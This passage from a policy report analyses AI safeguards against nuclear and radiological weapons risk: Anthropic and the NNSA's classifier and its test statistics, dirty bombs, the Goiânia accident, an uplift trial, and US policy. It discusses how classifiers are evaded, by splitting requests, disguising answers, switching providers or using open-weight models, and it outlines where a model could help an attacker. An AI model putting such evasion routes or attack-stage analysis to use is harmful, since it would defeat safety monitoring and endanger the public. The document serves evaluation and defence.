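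Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new nuclear weapons programme would be ten billion times as bad as one wrong refusal. If a textbook answer raised the chance of such a programme succeeding by one in a trillion, *M* would be a hundredth of *R*, and the model should answer unless it is about 99 percent sure that the user is building a bomb. If an answer solved a real problem in weapon design and raised the chance of success by one in ten thousand, *M* would be a million times *R*, and the model should refuse if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that the user is building a bomb.

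The subject therefore often matters more than the user. A model can explain how a centrifuge works to nearly anyone, but it should not help anyone design a weapon, however convincing their reasons. The signals matter mainly for subjects in between, such as running an enrichment plant, where the answer would help both an engineer and a secret weapons programme. Refusing these questions also achieves less than it used to, because users can turn to open-weight models. Yuchi and colleagues report that one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, had the highest overall accuracy on the Los Alamos benchmark, slightly ahead of the company's closed GPT-5.2.

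The most promising remedy for this middle group is to check who the customer is. A developer could give fuller answers to staff of licensed reactors, fuel plants and hospitals, much as Anthropic does for security researchers and biologists. Large companies can probably negotiate something like this already, but students and small firms can't, so the answers they get would still depend on how the model classifies a few typed sentences.

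## The nuclear-content classifier built by Anthropic and the NNSA

Anthropic built its nuclear classifier with the NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories. The classifier labels conversations as concerning or benign based on what people type. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA made it

NNSA staff drew on about a year of red-teaming Claude to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", which they shared with Anthropic. The indicators are meant to distinguish conversations about weapons development from ordinary discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Neither organization has published them.

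Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. The company hasn't explained how, but there are two common methods. One is to give a language model the list as written instructions and have it label each conversation. This is quick to build and easy to change when an expert revises an indicator. The other is to train a smaller model on many labelled examples, which takes longer but costs less to run on millions of conversations. Anthropic says its classifier can identify concerning questions in real time, which either method could probably do.

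Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on invented prompts because Anthropic did not want to hand over a large sample of its users' chats for weapons experts to grade. The NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300.

Each prompt had an expected label. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores agreed with the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle. This let the government's experts check the classifier without reading users' conversations.

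The weakness of this method is that the NNSA wrote both the indicators behind the classifier and the examples behind the test prompts. A high score shows that the classifier follows the NNSA's idea of a concerning conversation, but not that a real weapons programme would ask questions that fit this idea. The NNSA probably knows more than anyone else about what such a programme would ask, but outsiders have to trust its judgement.

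Repeating the cycle could also have inflated the score if Anthropic kept adjusting the classifier until it did well on the same prompts. Anthropic has not disclosed whether it wrote new prompts for the last round. Axios reported that the company used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier, but Anthropic mentions using them only for testing. If Anthropic used the same prompts for both, the test results would be much less reliable.

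The work took about four months at most. When Anthropic announced the classifier on 21 August 2025, it was already running on part of Claude's traffic.

### What the published percentages show

In the test, the classifier flagged 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones. Anthropic reports that 96.2 percent of the classifier's labels were correct, which it rounds to 96 percent in its news announcement.

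The classifier therefore missed 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts. Axios first reported these false negatives as false positives, meaning benign conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected its story.

Anthropic wrote of "hundreds" of prompts and gave the results as percentages, without stating how many prompts were benign. But a reader can work this out, because overall accuracy is an average of the two success rates, weighted by the number of prompts of each type. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

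*p* × 0.948 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 0.962

which gives *p* = 0.038/0.052, or about 0.73. Out of 300 prompts, about 80 would have been benign. With the rounded accuracy of 96 percent, *p* comes out at 0.77 and the number of benign prompts at about 70.

The answer is sensitive to rounding because the calculation divides one small number by another. An accuracy of "96 percent" could be anything from 95.5 to 96.5 percent, which allows between 38 and 100 benign prompts out of 300. The figures with one decimal place narrow the range to between 76 and 86.

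The number of errors must be a whole number, which further narrows the possible size of the test set. A set of exactly 300 prompts could not produce an accuracy of 96.2 percent, because 11 errors would give 96.3 percent and 12 would give 96.0. The smallest sets above 300 that fit all the published figures have 12 errors. For example, a set of 316 prompts would fit if 231 were concerning and 85 benign, and the classifier flagged 219 of the concerning ones. About 340 prompts with 13 errors would also fit. These estimates assume that all the figures come from a single round of testing on the set FedScoop described. If so, the set probably had between 80 and 100 benign prompts.

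Eighty-five benign conversations are too few to show that false positives are rare. If the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of benign conversations, its chance of flagging none of the 85 is (1 − *f*)^85. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent would have a 43 percent chance, so it could easily have produced the same result. The chance falls to 5 percent when *f* reaches about 3.5 percent, the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval. With 70 benign prompts, the limit would be 4.2 percent.

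Anthropic wrote that the result suggested the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". The test supports only the weaker claim that the classifier doesn't flag everything containing the word "uranium", and only if the benign prompts used such words.

The classifier missed 12 of 231 prompts, so its true detection rate for prompts of this kind is also uncertain and could plausibly be from about 91 to 97 percent. This uncertainty matters less, because a weapons project would probably involve many conversations, giving the classifier more than one chance to flag it.

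### Rare conversations and false alarms

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, but hardly any conversations in real use are, so the test results can't be assumed to hold there. In a hypothetical set of ten million conversations, 100 of them concerning, a program that labelled every conversation benign would be 99.999 percent accurate but would detect none of the concerning ones.

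At a detection rate of 94.8 percent, the classifier would flag about 95 of the 100 concerning conversations. The number of false alarms depends on the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | False alarms in ten million conversations | False alarms for each correct flag |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 400,000 | about 4,200 |
| 1% | about 100,000 | about 1,050 |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | about 11 |

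If a person spent one minute on each false alarm, reviewing them all would take more than three years of full-time work at the highest rate and about 17 hours at the lowest. Anthropic's test can't distinguish between the two lower rates and is only moderate evidence against the highest.

The top row is almost certainly too pessimistic for a whole chatbot service. Most people who use Claude ask about subjects such as spreadsheets and essays, which a nuclear classifier is unlikely to flag. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, so the limit of about 4 percent applies to conversations like those. If 10,000 of the ten million conversations were about nuclear subjects, a false-positive rate of 4 percent among them would produce about 400 false alarms, or roughly four for each correct flag. A small team could handle that. But the classifier would also have to be nearly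 perfect on the remaining conversations, where an error rate of only 0.01 percent would add about another thousand false alarms.

Anthropic would need to test the classifier on about 30,000 invented benign prompts, without a single false positive, to show that its false-positive rate is below 0.01 percent. It could more easily estimate the rate from the share of all real conversations that the classifier flags. Concerning conversations are so rare that this share is close to the false-positive rate, unless that rate is extremely low. Anthropic must be able to calculate the share for the traffic it monitors, and could publish it without revealing any of the indicators. Other companies would find it more useful than the 96 percent figure.

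### What happened on real traffic

Anthropic called the classifier an "experimental addition" to its safeguards and ran it on an unspecified percentage of Claude's traffic. It found real conversations "more complex and surprising" than the invented ones, which had been either clearly concerning or clearly benign. Anthropic wrote that the classifier still performed well, but gave no error rates.

The false alarms it described were conversations about events in the Middle East. If those events were the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the classifier was already running about two months before Anthropic announced it.

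News of this kind makes a classifier's job harder because people suddenly use the vocabulary of a weapons programme for innocent reasons. The false-positive rate therefore depends partly on current events. It could be low for months and then jump during a crisis, when reviewers would have far more conversations to check and missing a harmful one might be especially dangerous.

A second stage, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, cleared these conversations. An AI system summarizes flagged conversations and then reviews the summaries together. A single question about how close a country is to a nuclear bomb may look odd, but when hundreds of people ask about the same country in the same week, they are probably reacting to the news.

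The second stage can also make mistakes. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the classifier in the example above would pass on about 100,000 false alarms and 95 concerning conversations. If the summarising system then correctly cleared 99 percent of the false alarms but wrongly cleared 10 percent of the concerning conversations, about 1,000 false alarms and 85 concerning conversations would remain. There would be about 12 false alarms for each concerning conversation, down from about 1,000, but the two stages together would miss 15 of the 100 concerning conversations. Anthropic has not published how often its second stage wrongly clears a conversation. The second stage also cannot recover anything the classifier missed, because it reviews only conversations the classifier flagged.

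Anthropic described an accidental trial as evidence that the classifier catches what it should. Some of its red-teamers were testing Claude with deliberately concerning prompts, unaware that the classifier was running, and it flagged those prompts. This is in one way better evidence than the synthetic test, since the red-teamers were not writing prompts for the classifier to sort. But Anthropic did not disclose how many prompts they used or whether any got through, and professional testers may write more blatant requests than a cautious engineer would.

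Anthropic's announcement describes no case in which the classifier caught someone trying to build a weapon. Perhaps nobody had tried, or the company would not have made such a case public. Anthropic also did not explain what happens when both stages flag a user's conversation as concerning, or whether it would tell the government.

### Monitoring or blocking

Some news reports described the classifier differently. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) said it could block "concerning" conversations, "like those about building nuclear reactors", but the NNSA designed the indicators not to flag nuclear energy. Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, also described the classifier as a blocking tool and added that it would withhold information on making a dirty bomb.

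Anthropic writes about monitoring traffic and flagging conversations, and describes the indicators as signs of nuclear weapons development. It does not mention blocking answers or dirty bombs. A real-time system could also block answers, and Anthropic may have intended to add this later, but its account of the Middle East conversations makes more sense if the classifier was only flagging them for review.

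When a classifier blocks answers, each false positive leaves a user without one. If it only monitors, the user gets the answer but loses some privacy, and may never learn that the company looked at the conversation more closely. Even a monitor that misses nothing may flag a conversation too late, after the user has read the answer, and can then only help the company stop the next one.

Anthropic does block answers in other fields, where it accepts more errors. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that its cybersecurity classifiers will go on blocking some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution", because the model has become more capable and the company wants a wider safety margin. Anthropic would face the same choice with a nuclear classifier that blocked answers. Classifiers usually produce a score, and the developer decides how high it must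 be before the system acts. A lower threshold would catch some of the 5.2 percent that Anthropic's classifier missed, but it would also block more harmless questions from reactor engineers.

### Conversations the classifier does not see

The simplest gap is the traffic that Anthropic does not monitor. If Anthropic checked a random 10 percent of conversations, the classifier would catch a single concerning conversation less than 10 percent of the time. If someone had twenty such conversations, it would have about an 86 percent chance of flagging at least one. The 86 percent figure assumes that Anthropic picks conversations at random. If it picked customers instead, it would monitor some people all the time and others never. Anthropic may have extended the classifier to more of Claude's traffic since August 2025.

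A classifier protects only the conversations it is run on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. The filters were for chemical and biological weapons, and nothing suggests that the nuclear classifier had the same problem. But the lapse left a very large number of conversations unprotected, even though Anthropic considered the biological danger serious enough to block answers.

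People can also try to hide what they are asking. Anthropic acknowledged that testers had got harmful material past earlier versions of its classifiers for other dangers by splitting it into harmless-looking parts or disguising the model's answers. The nuclear classifier is likely to have similar weaknesses. How serious they are depends on how much text it considers at a time, which Anthropic describes variously as "queries", "exchanges" and "conversations". A user could split a question within one chat if the classifier judges each message alone, but would have to spread it over several chats if it judges whole conversations.

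The summarising stage analyses several conversations together, but it misses them if none is suspicious enough on its own for the classifier to flag. Anthropic could close this gap by also summarising a sample of unflagged nuclear conversations, though this would cost money and reduce users' privacy.

The classifier would probably also miss most conversations about threats to nuclear sites, unless the NNSA's list of indicators of weapons development is broader than Anthropic's description of it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, nuclear security experts at its workshops considered the theft of weapons-usable material and sabotage that releases a lot of radiation the most severe outcomes. Someone planning either might never ask how a bomb works. They might instead ask about buildings, delivery routes or the habits of staff, as they would if they were planning to rob a warehouse. The Forum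 notes that knowledge that is harmful by itself is harder to identify here than in biology or chemistry.

### Other providers and open-weight models

A person Anthropic bans can open an account with another company. That company may have its own monitoring, but it may not look for the same signs, and it won't know what the person has already asked Claude. Someone could also split a project between several providers, none of which would see enough of it to be alarmed.

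Open-weight models are harder to protect with a classifier. Anthropic can run one on Claude because every conversation passes through computers that the company or a business partner controls. When people run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer never sees what they type. The developer could include a classifier in the download, but it would be a separate program that users could leave out. A classifier can still protect a website that offers an open-weight model to the public, if the site's owner chooses to use one.

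This gap matters most for the most worrying users. A government with competent engineers and a secret weapons programme has good reason to avoid an American company's chatbot, with or without a classifier, because its questions would reveal that the programme exists and where it is stuck. Such a government would rather download a model and run it in a closed building. It would accept a somewhat weaker model to keep its work secret, and the Los Alamos benchmark suggests that the difference in performance may be small on civilian nuclear questions.

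The classifier is therefore most likely to catch amateurs, careless people, and the occasional professional who doesn't expect to be monitored. Catching them is still worthwhile, and the classifier also makes the best closed models less attractive for a weapons project. This second benefit lasts as long as those models are more capable than open-weight ones.

For a downloaded model, any protection has to be in the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum mentions removing certain information from models as a possible safeguard and links to research on filtering training text, but it considers the effectiveness of such filtering an open question. Nuclear subjects look like a difficult case, because a model trained without texts on bomb design can still learn the underlying physics from reactor textbooks, and its user can give it other documents. Removing the textbooks as well would make the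 model useless to the civilian nuclear industry.

### The plan to share it, and whether anyone adopted it

Anthropic hoped other companies would copy the idea. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum as a "blueprint" for any AI developer willing to work with the NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily implement the tool.

Any large AI company can build a classifier from a good list of indicators, and the programming may well be easy, but writing the list is the hard part. The NNSA wrote its list for Anthropic's staff at a particular classification level, so another company would probably need the agency's permission to use it. A company that knew only the approach would have to persuade the NNSA to supply a list, or write its own without the government's knowledge of weapons.

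Sharing the classifier too widely would also carry a risk, because anyone with a copy could keep rewording a question until the classifier passed it, then put that version to Claude. An industry forum is therefore a sensible place to share it, but many developers are not members. Axios named Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as Anthropic's partners in the Frontier Model Forum. In August 2026 the Forum's front page displayed the names of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Neither list includes xAI or any of the Chinese companies that publish open-weight models.

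No other company appears to have announced by late 2026 that it uses the classifier or has built a similar one with the NNSA. The Forum's January 2026 research update, published five months after Anthropic's announcement, presents classifiers as something developers could use. It links to Anthropic's post but names no company that had followed its example. The update also describes classifiers as flagging "keywords", which understates what they can do, since a keyword filter would have trouble letting through the news stories and homework that Anthropic wanted to allow.

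This silence is weak evidence that nobody adopted it. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, a page on the group's nuclear work, says the group publishes on this subject only after careful expert review, because publications about AI and nuclear threats could themselves be hazardous. The page lists developing a shared understanding of "mitigation measures" among the group's aims, and its only news item is the Axios story about Anthropic's classifier. A member company might have adopted the method and chosen not to announce it. But AI companies usually publicise their safety work, and Anthropic announced its own classifier without any apparent harm.

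It is unclear how much Anthropic still relies on the classifier. When the company published its compliance framework for California's AI safety law, which took effect in January 2026, it said the framework covers radiological and nuclear threats, so the classifier would be clearly relevant to it. The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 describes safeguards for fields "such as biology and cybersecurity". For chemical and biological weapons, the card lists real-time classifiers, controls on who can get an exemption from them, and rewards for people who find ways around them. Its summary of the model's safeguards does not mention the nuclear classifier. Anthropic may now be running that classifier on all of Claude's traffic, or it may have ended the experiment. It seems to have published no new performance figures for the classifier since August 2025.

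## Dirty bombs as a separate thing to test for

Anthropic designed its nuclear classifier to allow discussions of nuclear medicine. That makes sense for catching people who want to build a nuclear weapon, but someone planning a dirty bomb would be interested in the kind of material that hospitals use. Tests of AI models have a similar problem. A dirty bomb needs no chain reaction, plutonium or enriched uranium, so a model could get every question on nuclear weapon design wrong and still be some help in making one.

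### What the devices do

A May 2026 guide from the Energy Department (DOE) distinguishes dispersal devices, which include dirty bombs, from radiation exposure devices, which give off radiation to injure people. Removing an exposure device leaves little to clean up, but a dispersal device can put streets and buildings off limits for days to years.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Dirty Bombs* (2011), an attack with a dispersal device would probably expose few people to more than a few rem (a unit of radiation dose) per year, even if they stayed in the area without shelter. US rules allow radiation workers up to 5 rem a year, and the average American gets about 0.6 rem a year from medical and natural sources. The cleanup could cost from less than a billion dollars to tens of billions.

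The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear safety and checks for weapons programmes, ranks radioactive sources in five categories. Regulators use this system, set out in the IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* (2005), to decide how closely to control a source. The ranking compares each source with the smallest amount of its radioactive material that could permanently injure someone who handled it or came into contact with it.

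| Category | Amount, compared with the smallest amount that could cause permanent injury |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 1,000 times as much |
| 2 | From 10 to 1,000 times as much |
| 3 | From 1 to 10 times as much |
| 4 and 5 | Less, and unlikely to cause permanent injury |

This scale is useful for judging how dangerous a source is to a person standing next to it, but it is a poor guide to cleanup costs. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that a 2019 accident at the University of Washington involved less than a category 3 quantity and led to $156 million in cleanup and other costs. GAO expects a dirty bomb with a category 3 quantity to cause billions of dollars of damage and hundreds of deaths, most of them from the evacuation.

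The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told The Washington Times (2024) that it still treats quick deaths and direct health effects from radiation as the main consequences of concern. Most dirty bombs are a minor danger by that measure, but a serious one by GAO's, which includes economic costs and evacuation. People who design tests for AI models also have to choose which harms to count. A test that counts only casualties will miss a plan that would hurt hardly anyone but close a city centre.

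### The accident at Goiânia

The best evidence on what loose radioactive material does to a city comes from an accident in Brazil. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) describes how a private radiotherapy clinic moved around the end of 1985 and left a cancer-treatment machine behind without telling the licensing authority. In 1987 two people who thought the machine might have scrap value removed the part containing the radioactive source, carried it home and broke it open. A junkyard owner bought the remains and noticed that the contents glowed blue in the dark. Friends and relatives came to look, and several families received fragments the size of rice grains. After five days several people were ill. One of them suspected that the glowing material was the cause and took what was left of it to the public health department.

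Four people died within four weeks of entering hospital. According to the IAEA's abstract of the same report, 28 people suffered radiation burns. Officials checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated. They evacuated 200 people from 41 houses, demolished seven houses and removed 3,500 cubic metres of waste, which filled more than 275 lorries. The work lasted until March 1988. According to the International Radiation Protection Association's article *Goiania's Legacy*, the waste is now in a repository on the edge of the city and has to stay isolated for 300 years.

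Much of this cost came from decisions officials made afterwards. Under strong political and public pressure, they set much stricter cleanup limits than a cost-benefit analysis would have produced, and the IAEA blames those limits for the large volume of waste. Identical releases in two cities could therefore cost very different amounts, and an expert grading a plan on paper can't predict that part of the harm from the physics.

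Goiânia is an imperfect guide to an attack. Some of the victims rubbed the powder on their skin or ate with contaminated hands, because for days nobody knew what it was. After an explosion, the authorities would probably find the radiation much sooner and warn people to stay away. But the main contamination in Goiânia covered only about one square kilometre, and an attack on a busy port or financial district could do far more economic damage.

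### Getting the material

States can't guard ordinary radioactive sources as closely as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because thousands of hospitals, factories and research centres use them. Getting the material is still the main barrier to making a dirty bomb, but that barrier is much lower than for a nuclear weapon.

GAO reported in 2022 that its investigators had tested the NRC's licence checks by setting up fake companies, forging a licence and buying a dangerous quantity of radioactive material from two American sellers. The investigators refused the deliveries, so the material went back safely. GAO concluded that the checks did not adequately prevent such purchases, and recommended that sellers confirm more licences with the NRC. The NRC agreed that the checks should change, but thought the likely consequences of an attack too small to justify an emergency order. In a letter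 to GAO, the NRC (2023) wrote that it had already begun work on a new rule in December 2021. In a second report, *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), GAO still asked Congress to consider requiring stronger checks.

Some people can steal radioactive material instead of buying it. In April 2019, police arrested an Arizona technician who had stolen radioactive devices from his workplace. According to a court filing that GAO cites, he intended to release the material at a shopping mall. NRC officials told GAO of 34 thefts and acts of sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk material since 1990.

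Neither case required a chatbot. GAO's sellers delivered in November 2021 and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and its investigators used only publicly available information and technology. An AI model could therefore have helped skilled investigators very little at this step. It might help a beginner more, which a test can measure.

### Where a model could help

An attacker has to choose a plan, get the material, handle it without being badly hurt, assemble a device, use it and avoid arrest. A model could in principle give advice at each stage, but the kinds of advice would be very different. Handling and assembly involve some physics and radiation safety. Getting the material is mostly a matter of theft, deception or inside access, and avoiding arrest depends on judgement about people and police. A test of nuclear knowledge covers at most handling and assembly, so it could miss a model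 that is good at general planning, which might be most useful for getting the material and avoiding arrest.

The *Dirty Bombs* report lists possible reasons why terrorists had not carried out a successful dirty bomb attack by 2011: radioactive material is difficult to handle, they may have lacked the expertise to make an effective weapon, security had improved, and ordinary bombs were easier. An AI model could help with the lack of expertise and perhaps with handling the material. It could do little about physical security, or to change the fact that conventional explosives already serve most terrorists' purposes.

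Fear is a large part of the harm from a dirty bomb, so a false threat can do damage even if the sender has no radioactive material. A model could help someone write a threat that sounds technically informed. DOE counts methods for judging whether a threat is credible among the sensitive subjects. The NNSA is unusually well placed to test whether a model's fake threats would fool the specialists, which a set of multiple-choice questions would not measure.

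### Measuring uplift against a web search

A model is less likely to improve on a web search for dirty bombs than for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant science is in public textbooks on radiation protection and medicine. The natural test is therefore a trial in which some people plan with the model, others plan with only a search engine, and experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them.

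Government secrets also matter less in this trial. Many physicists and health specialists without security clearances can judge an answer about radiation, so a company can recruit its own. The government also has less secret experience with dirty bombs than with nuclear weapons. DOE states that it has never built a dispersal or exposure device, though the Congressional Research Service reports development work on radiological weapons that seems to have ended by the mid-1950s. Government experts know a great deal from studies, but they have nothing comparable to the nuclear tests that showed which bomb designs worked.

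DOE warns that information about radiological devices could still be Restricted Data, because the legal definition of atomic energy includes energy from radioactive decay. Sensitive subjects include the design of these devices, how effective different designs are, and how the US detects them. A company that collects dozens of attack plans and has experts mark the best ones is also creating a dangerous document, whatever its legal status. The NNSA could help by checking a sample of the grades against what it knows and advising companies on how to store the plans.

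### The one published trial

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of this kind and described it in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. It appears to be the only published trial that measures radiological uplift separately. They list ten earlier studies of whether AI helps people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nine dealt only or mainly with biology. The other, by Anthropic in 2024, pooled all four types of weapon across 30 experts and found no significant effect.

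The researchers, from Amazon and the security consultancy Nemesys Insights, had 527 non-experts write plans for a hypothetical attack. About 120 worked on the radiological task. These participants had taken at least one college course that covered radiation but had not finished a physics degree. One group had a search engine, and a second had a frontier model that its developer had not yet released. A third spent six hours planning with the search engine, then four hours on another day revising the plan with the model. At least two technical experts and two specialists in subjects such as terrorism or policing graded each plan.

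With three groups, the trial could measure both whether the model helps someone write a plan from scratch and whether it helps someone improve a plan they already have. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as "material" only if at least one score rose in both comparisons, by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the result was "slightly above" the threshold, according to the paper's summary table.

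Graders rated the model's instruction as good as an expert's, or better, in 68 percent of the radiological cases and 69 percent of the chemical ones. Yet the model gave no material uplift in chemistry. Expert-sounding answers are evidently not enough to produce uplift. A company that tested only the quality of its model's answers would have judged the two dangers about equal.

The model may also have helped with weapons other than radiological ones, but by too little to count under the rule. On a scale from 0 to 100 percent, the rule requires a rise of ten percentage points, so a change from 2 percent to 8 percent would not count even though it quadruples the estimated chance of success. Technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 7 percent chance of releasing the agent, so the gain on that score would have been too small even if the plans made without the model had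 scored zero. The model could still have met the threshold on another score, such as accuracy. Dirty bombs are easier to make, which leaves more room for a model to raise the scores.

The paper's separate measure, "reliability," is weaker evidence. The graders gave the AI-assisted radiological plans an average chance of about 23 percent of delivering the weapon. Gupta and colleagues used the historical rate as the bar. Of 42 known radiological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, 3 led to its use, or about 7 percent, so the plans passed easily. The chemical plans, at 11 percent, failed because 55 percent of chemical plots had led to use. The method therefore sets the lowest bar for the weapon that attackers have found hardest to use. It also has no comparison group, so plans written with only a search engine might have passed too.

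The graders may have been too generous. They estimated about a one-in-five chance that the plans would cause mass casualties, but none of the 42 real plots hurt 100 people, and the worst hurt 50. A written plan isn't tested by real obstacles such as suspicious suppliers or frightened accomplices. This matters less for the main comparison, as long as the graders were equally generous to both groups.

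Six hours is also very little time. With a search engine and a month, the participants without the model might have caught up, which would mean the model mainly saved time. Saving time would still matter, because the police have fewer chances to notice a project that takes only a weekend.

Before release, Amazon added training examples aimed at the kinds of help found in the trial and updated the filter that checks the model's conversations. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a follow-up test, but they give no figures. Largely the same people designed the standard, ran the trial and approved the repair. Their work is more credible because they published the method and an unwelcome result, and it would be more credible still if another team repeated the trial on a different company's model.

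The search engine is also likely to become the wrong baseline, because by late 2026 anyone can use several capable chatbots, or download a model and run it privately. A developer deciding whether to release a new model needs to compare it with the best model already available, which shows how much the release would add to the danger. A government deciding how well to guard radioactive sources needs the comparison with a search engine, which shows how much AI as a whole has changed the danger. Two additional groups of participants would provide both comparisons.

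### "Radiological" in rules and safeguards

The word "radiological" appears in most official and company documents, usually next to "nuclear", but often no one has done separate work on radiological risk. The 2024 memorandum required the NNSA to test for both risks. The agency has not disclosed whether it asked Claude any radiological questions, or how many.

The classifier seems to have been built only for nuclear risk, since Anthropic's announcement does not contain the word "radiological". Detecting plans for dirty bombs too would make it much harder to tell harmless conversations from harmful ones, because a radiation therapist and a would-be attacker could use the same words about the same machine. The classifier would have to rely more on users' intentions than on the subject.

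OpenAI's combined scores don't show how its models did on radiological questions alone, and Anthropic's current weapons thresholds don't cover radiological weapons. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists two catastrophic outcomes for chemical and biological weapons: the spread of medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skills, and the spread of high-impact biological weapons to skilled people. A dirty bomb would fit the first description very well if it weren't limited to chemical and biological weapons. Gupta and colleagues count Amazon's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as covering all four types of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

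A framework that covers radiological weapons doesn't guarantee that a model will be tested for them. In 2025 Amazon judged its Nova Premier model safe under a heading that included radiological and nuclear weapons. Outside experts had graded the model's answers to 120 prompts, but according to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, 60 were about synthetic biology and 60 about microbiology and delivery systems. A year later, a trial led by Amazon researchers found its clearest warning sign in a field that the earlier tests had barely covered. The trial used a different model, so it doesn't show that Nova Premier had the same problem, but Amazon's published tests would not have found it.

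The Congressional Research Service made a similar complaint about the phrase "weapon of mass destruction" long before anyone tested chatbots, arguing that it groups together weapons that work differently and need different responses. It preferred "CBRN", which at least lists the four types, but a company can still use that label for results that cover only viruses.

### Whether dirty bombs deserve priority

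The argument for testing for dirty bombs first is that more people could plausibly carry out an attack with one. The National Academies judged terrorists more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear explosive, and NNSA officials told GAO in 2022 that threat assessments showed growing interest. A small group, or one person whose job gives them access to radioactive material, might lack only some knowledge and confidence. Such people are also more likely than a government weapons programme to ask an ordinary chatbot for help. The one published trial that tested for radiological uplift found some.

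However, a dirty bomb would do far less harm than a nuclear weapon, and its science is mostly public. Testers' time is also limited. The NNSA's weapon designers can assess things that nobody outside government can, and they would have less time for that work if they also graded radiological questions that a university physicist could handle.

The balance depends on how much a model changes each danger. As an invented example, if a terrorist nuclear attack would be a thousand times as bad as a dirty bomb but a thousand times less likely, the expected harm from each is the same. If a new model then makes a dirty bomb 10 percent more likely and a nuclear attack 1 percent more likely, it adds ten times as much expected harm through dirty bombs as through nuclear attacks. Swapping the percentages reverses the result. Published expert estimates of these percentages are hard to find for radiological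 devices, which is a good reason to run more trials.

Companies should probably do most of the radiological testing, using experts without security clearances, and the NNSA should check their work. This would divert few resources from the agency's nuclear work.

Securing or replacing radioactive sources would still reduce the risk more than testing AI models can. Guarding a source well protects it against every attacker, including one who uses an open-weight model or no AI. A hospital that replaces its source with a machine containing no radioactive material no longer has a source to steal. The NNSA already works on both. Its *DNN Sentinel* (2026) describes training for trucking companies that carry radioactive material, and research to replace the sources in more than 1,700 tools used in oil and gas exploration. One substitute reached a commercial milestone in the 2025 fiscal year.

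Replacing radioactive sources is slow, and some uses have no good substitute yet. In 2008, two decades after the Goiânia accident, the National Research Council was still recommending that the government promote safer alternatives to some medical and research sources. Changing an AI model is quicker. Amazon did it before release, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected to need up to two years to write a rule on checking licences. But Amazon's fix affects only one model, whereas a licence check applies to buyers regardless of which chatbot they used.

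## What happened to the testing mandate in 2025 and 2026

Amazon ran its radiological trial without any instruction from the government. The NNSA can also test AI models without one, and it did so for months before the 2024 memorandum. But the memorandum, which lasted less than twenty months, set deadlines for the agency, required it to prepare a yearly assessment and gave it clear responsibility for the testing.

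### The order goes and the memorandum stays

President Trump's revocation of the 2023 order on 20 January 2025 had little effect on the Energy Department's testing of AI models for nuclear risk. The order's only firm deadline for the department's testing work had passed six months earlier, and the revocation did not close the testbeds. The revocation affected AI companies more, because they no longer had to report the red-team results for their largest models to the Commerce Department. But the order's interim reporting rules had not covered nuclear weapons, so the end of that requirement also made little difference to testing for nuclear risk.

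Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes the order as telling senior officials to terminate all the measures the Biden administration had adopted to regulate advanced AI models. The 2024 memorandum stayed in force. It was a separate directive, so revoking the 2023 order did not cancel it. Its nuclear section also imposed duties on the Energy Department, not on companies, so an official looking for regulations to abolish might reasonably have passed over it.

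In July 2025 the White House released its AI Action Plan. As Klare recounts, the plan treated AI as a race, mainly with China, and called for removing "unnecessary regulatory barriers". It also recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national security risks, including help with nuclear and radiological weapons. CAISI was to lead this work with other agencies that had relevant expertise.

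This did not fit well with the memorandum, in which Biden had kept CAISI's predecessor out of nuclear testing and given the Energy Department the lead. The memorandum presumably prevailed while both were in force, because it was a presidential instruction to agencies and the Action Plan only made recommendations. Since June 2026 only the plan has remained, and anyone who read it alone would conclude that CAISI leads on nuclear risk and the NNSA helps.

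### Early access for the government, based on cyber skills

Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gave the government a new way to see models before release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. National security agencies build a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, and the director of the NSA decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive them.

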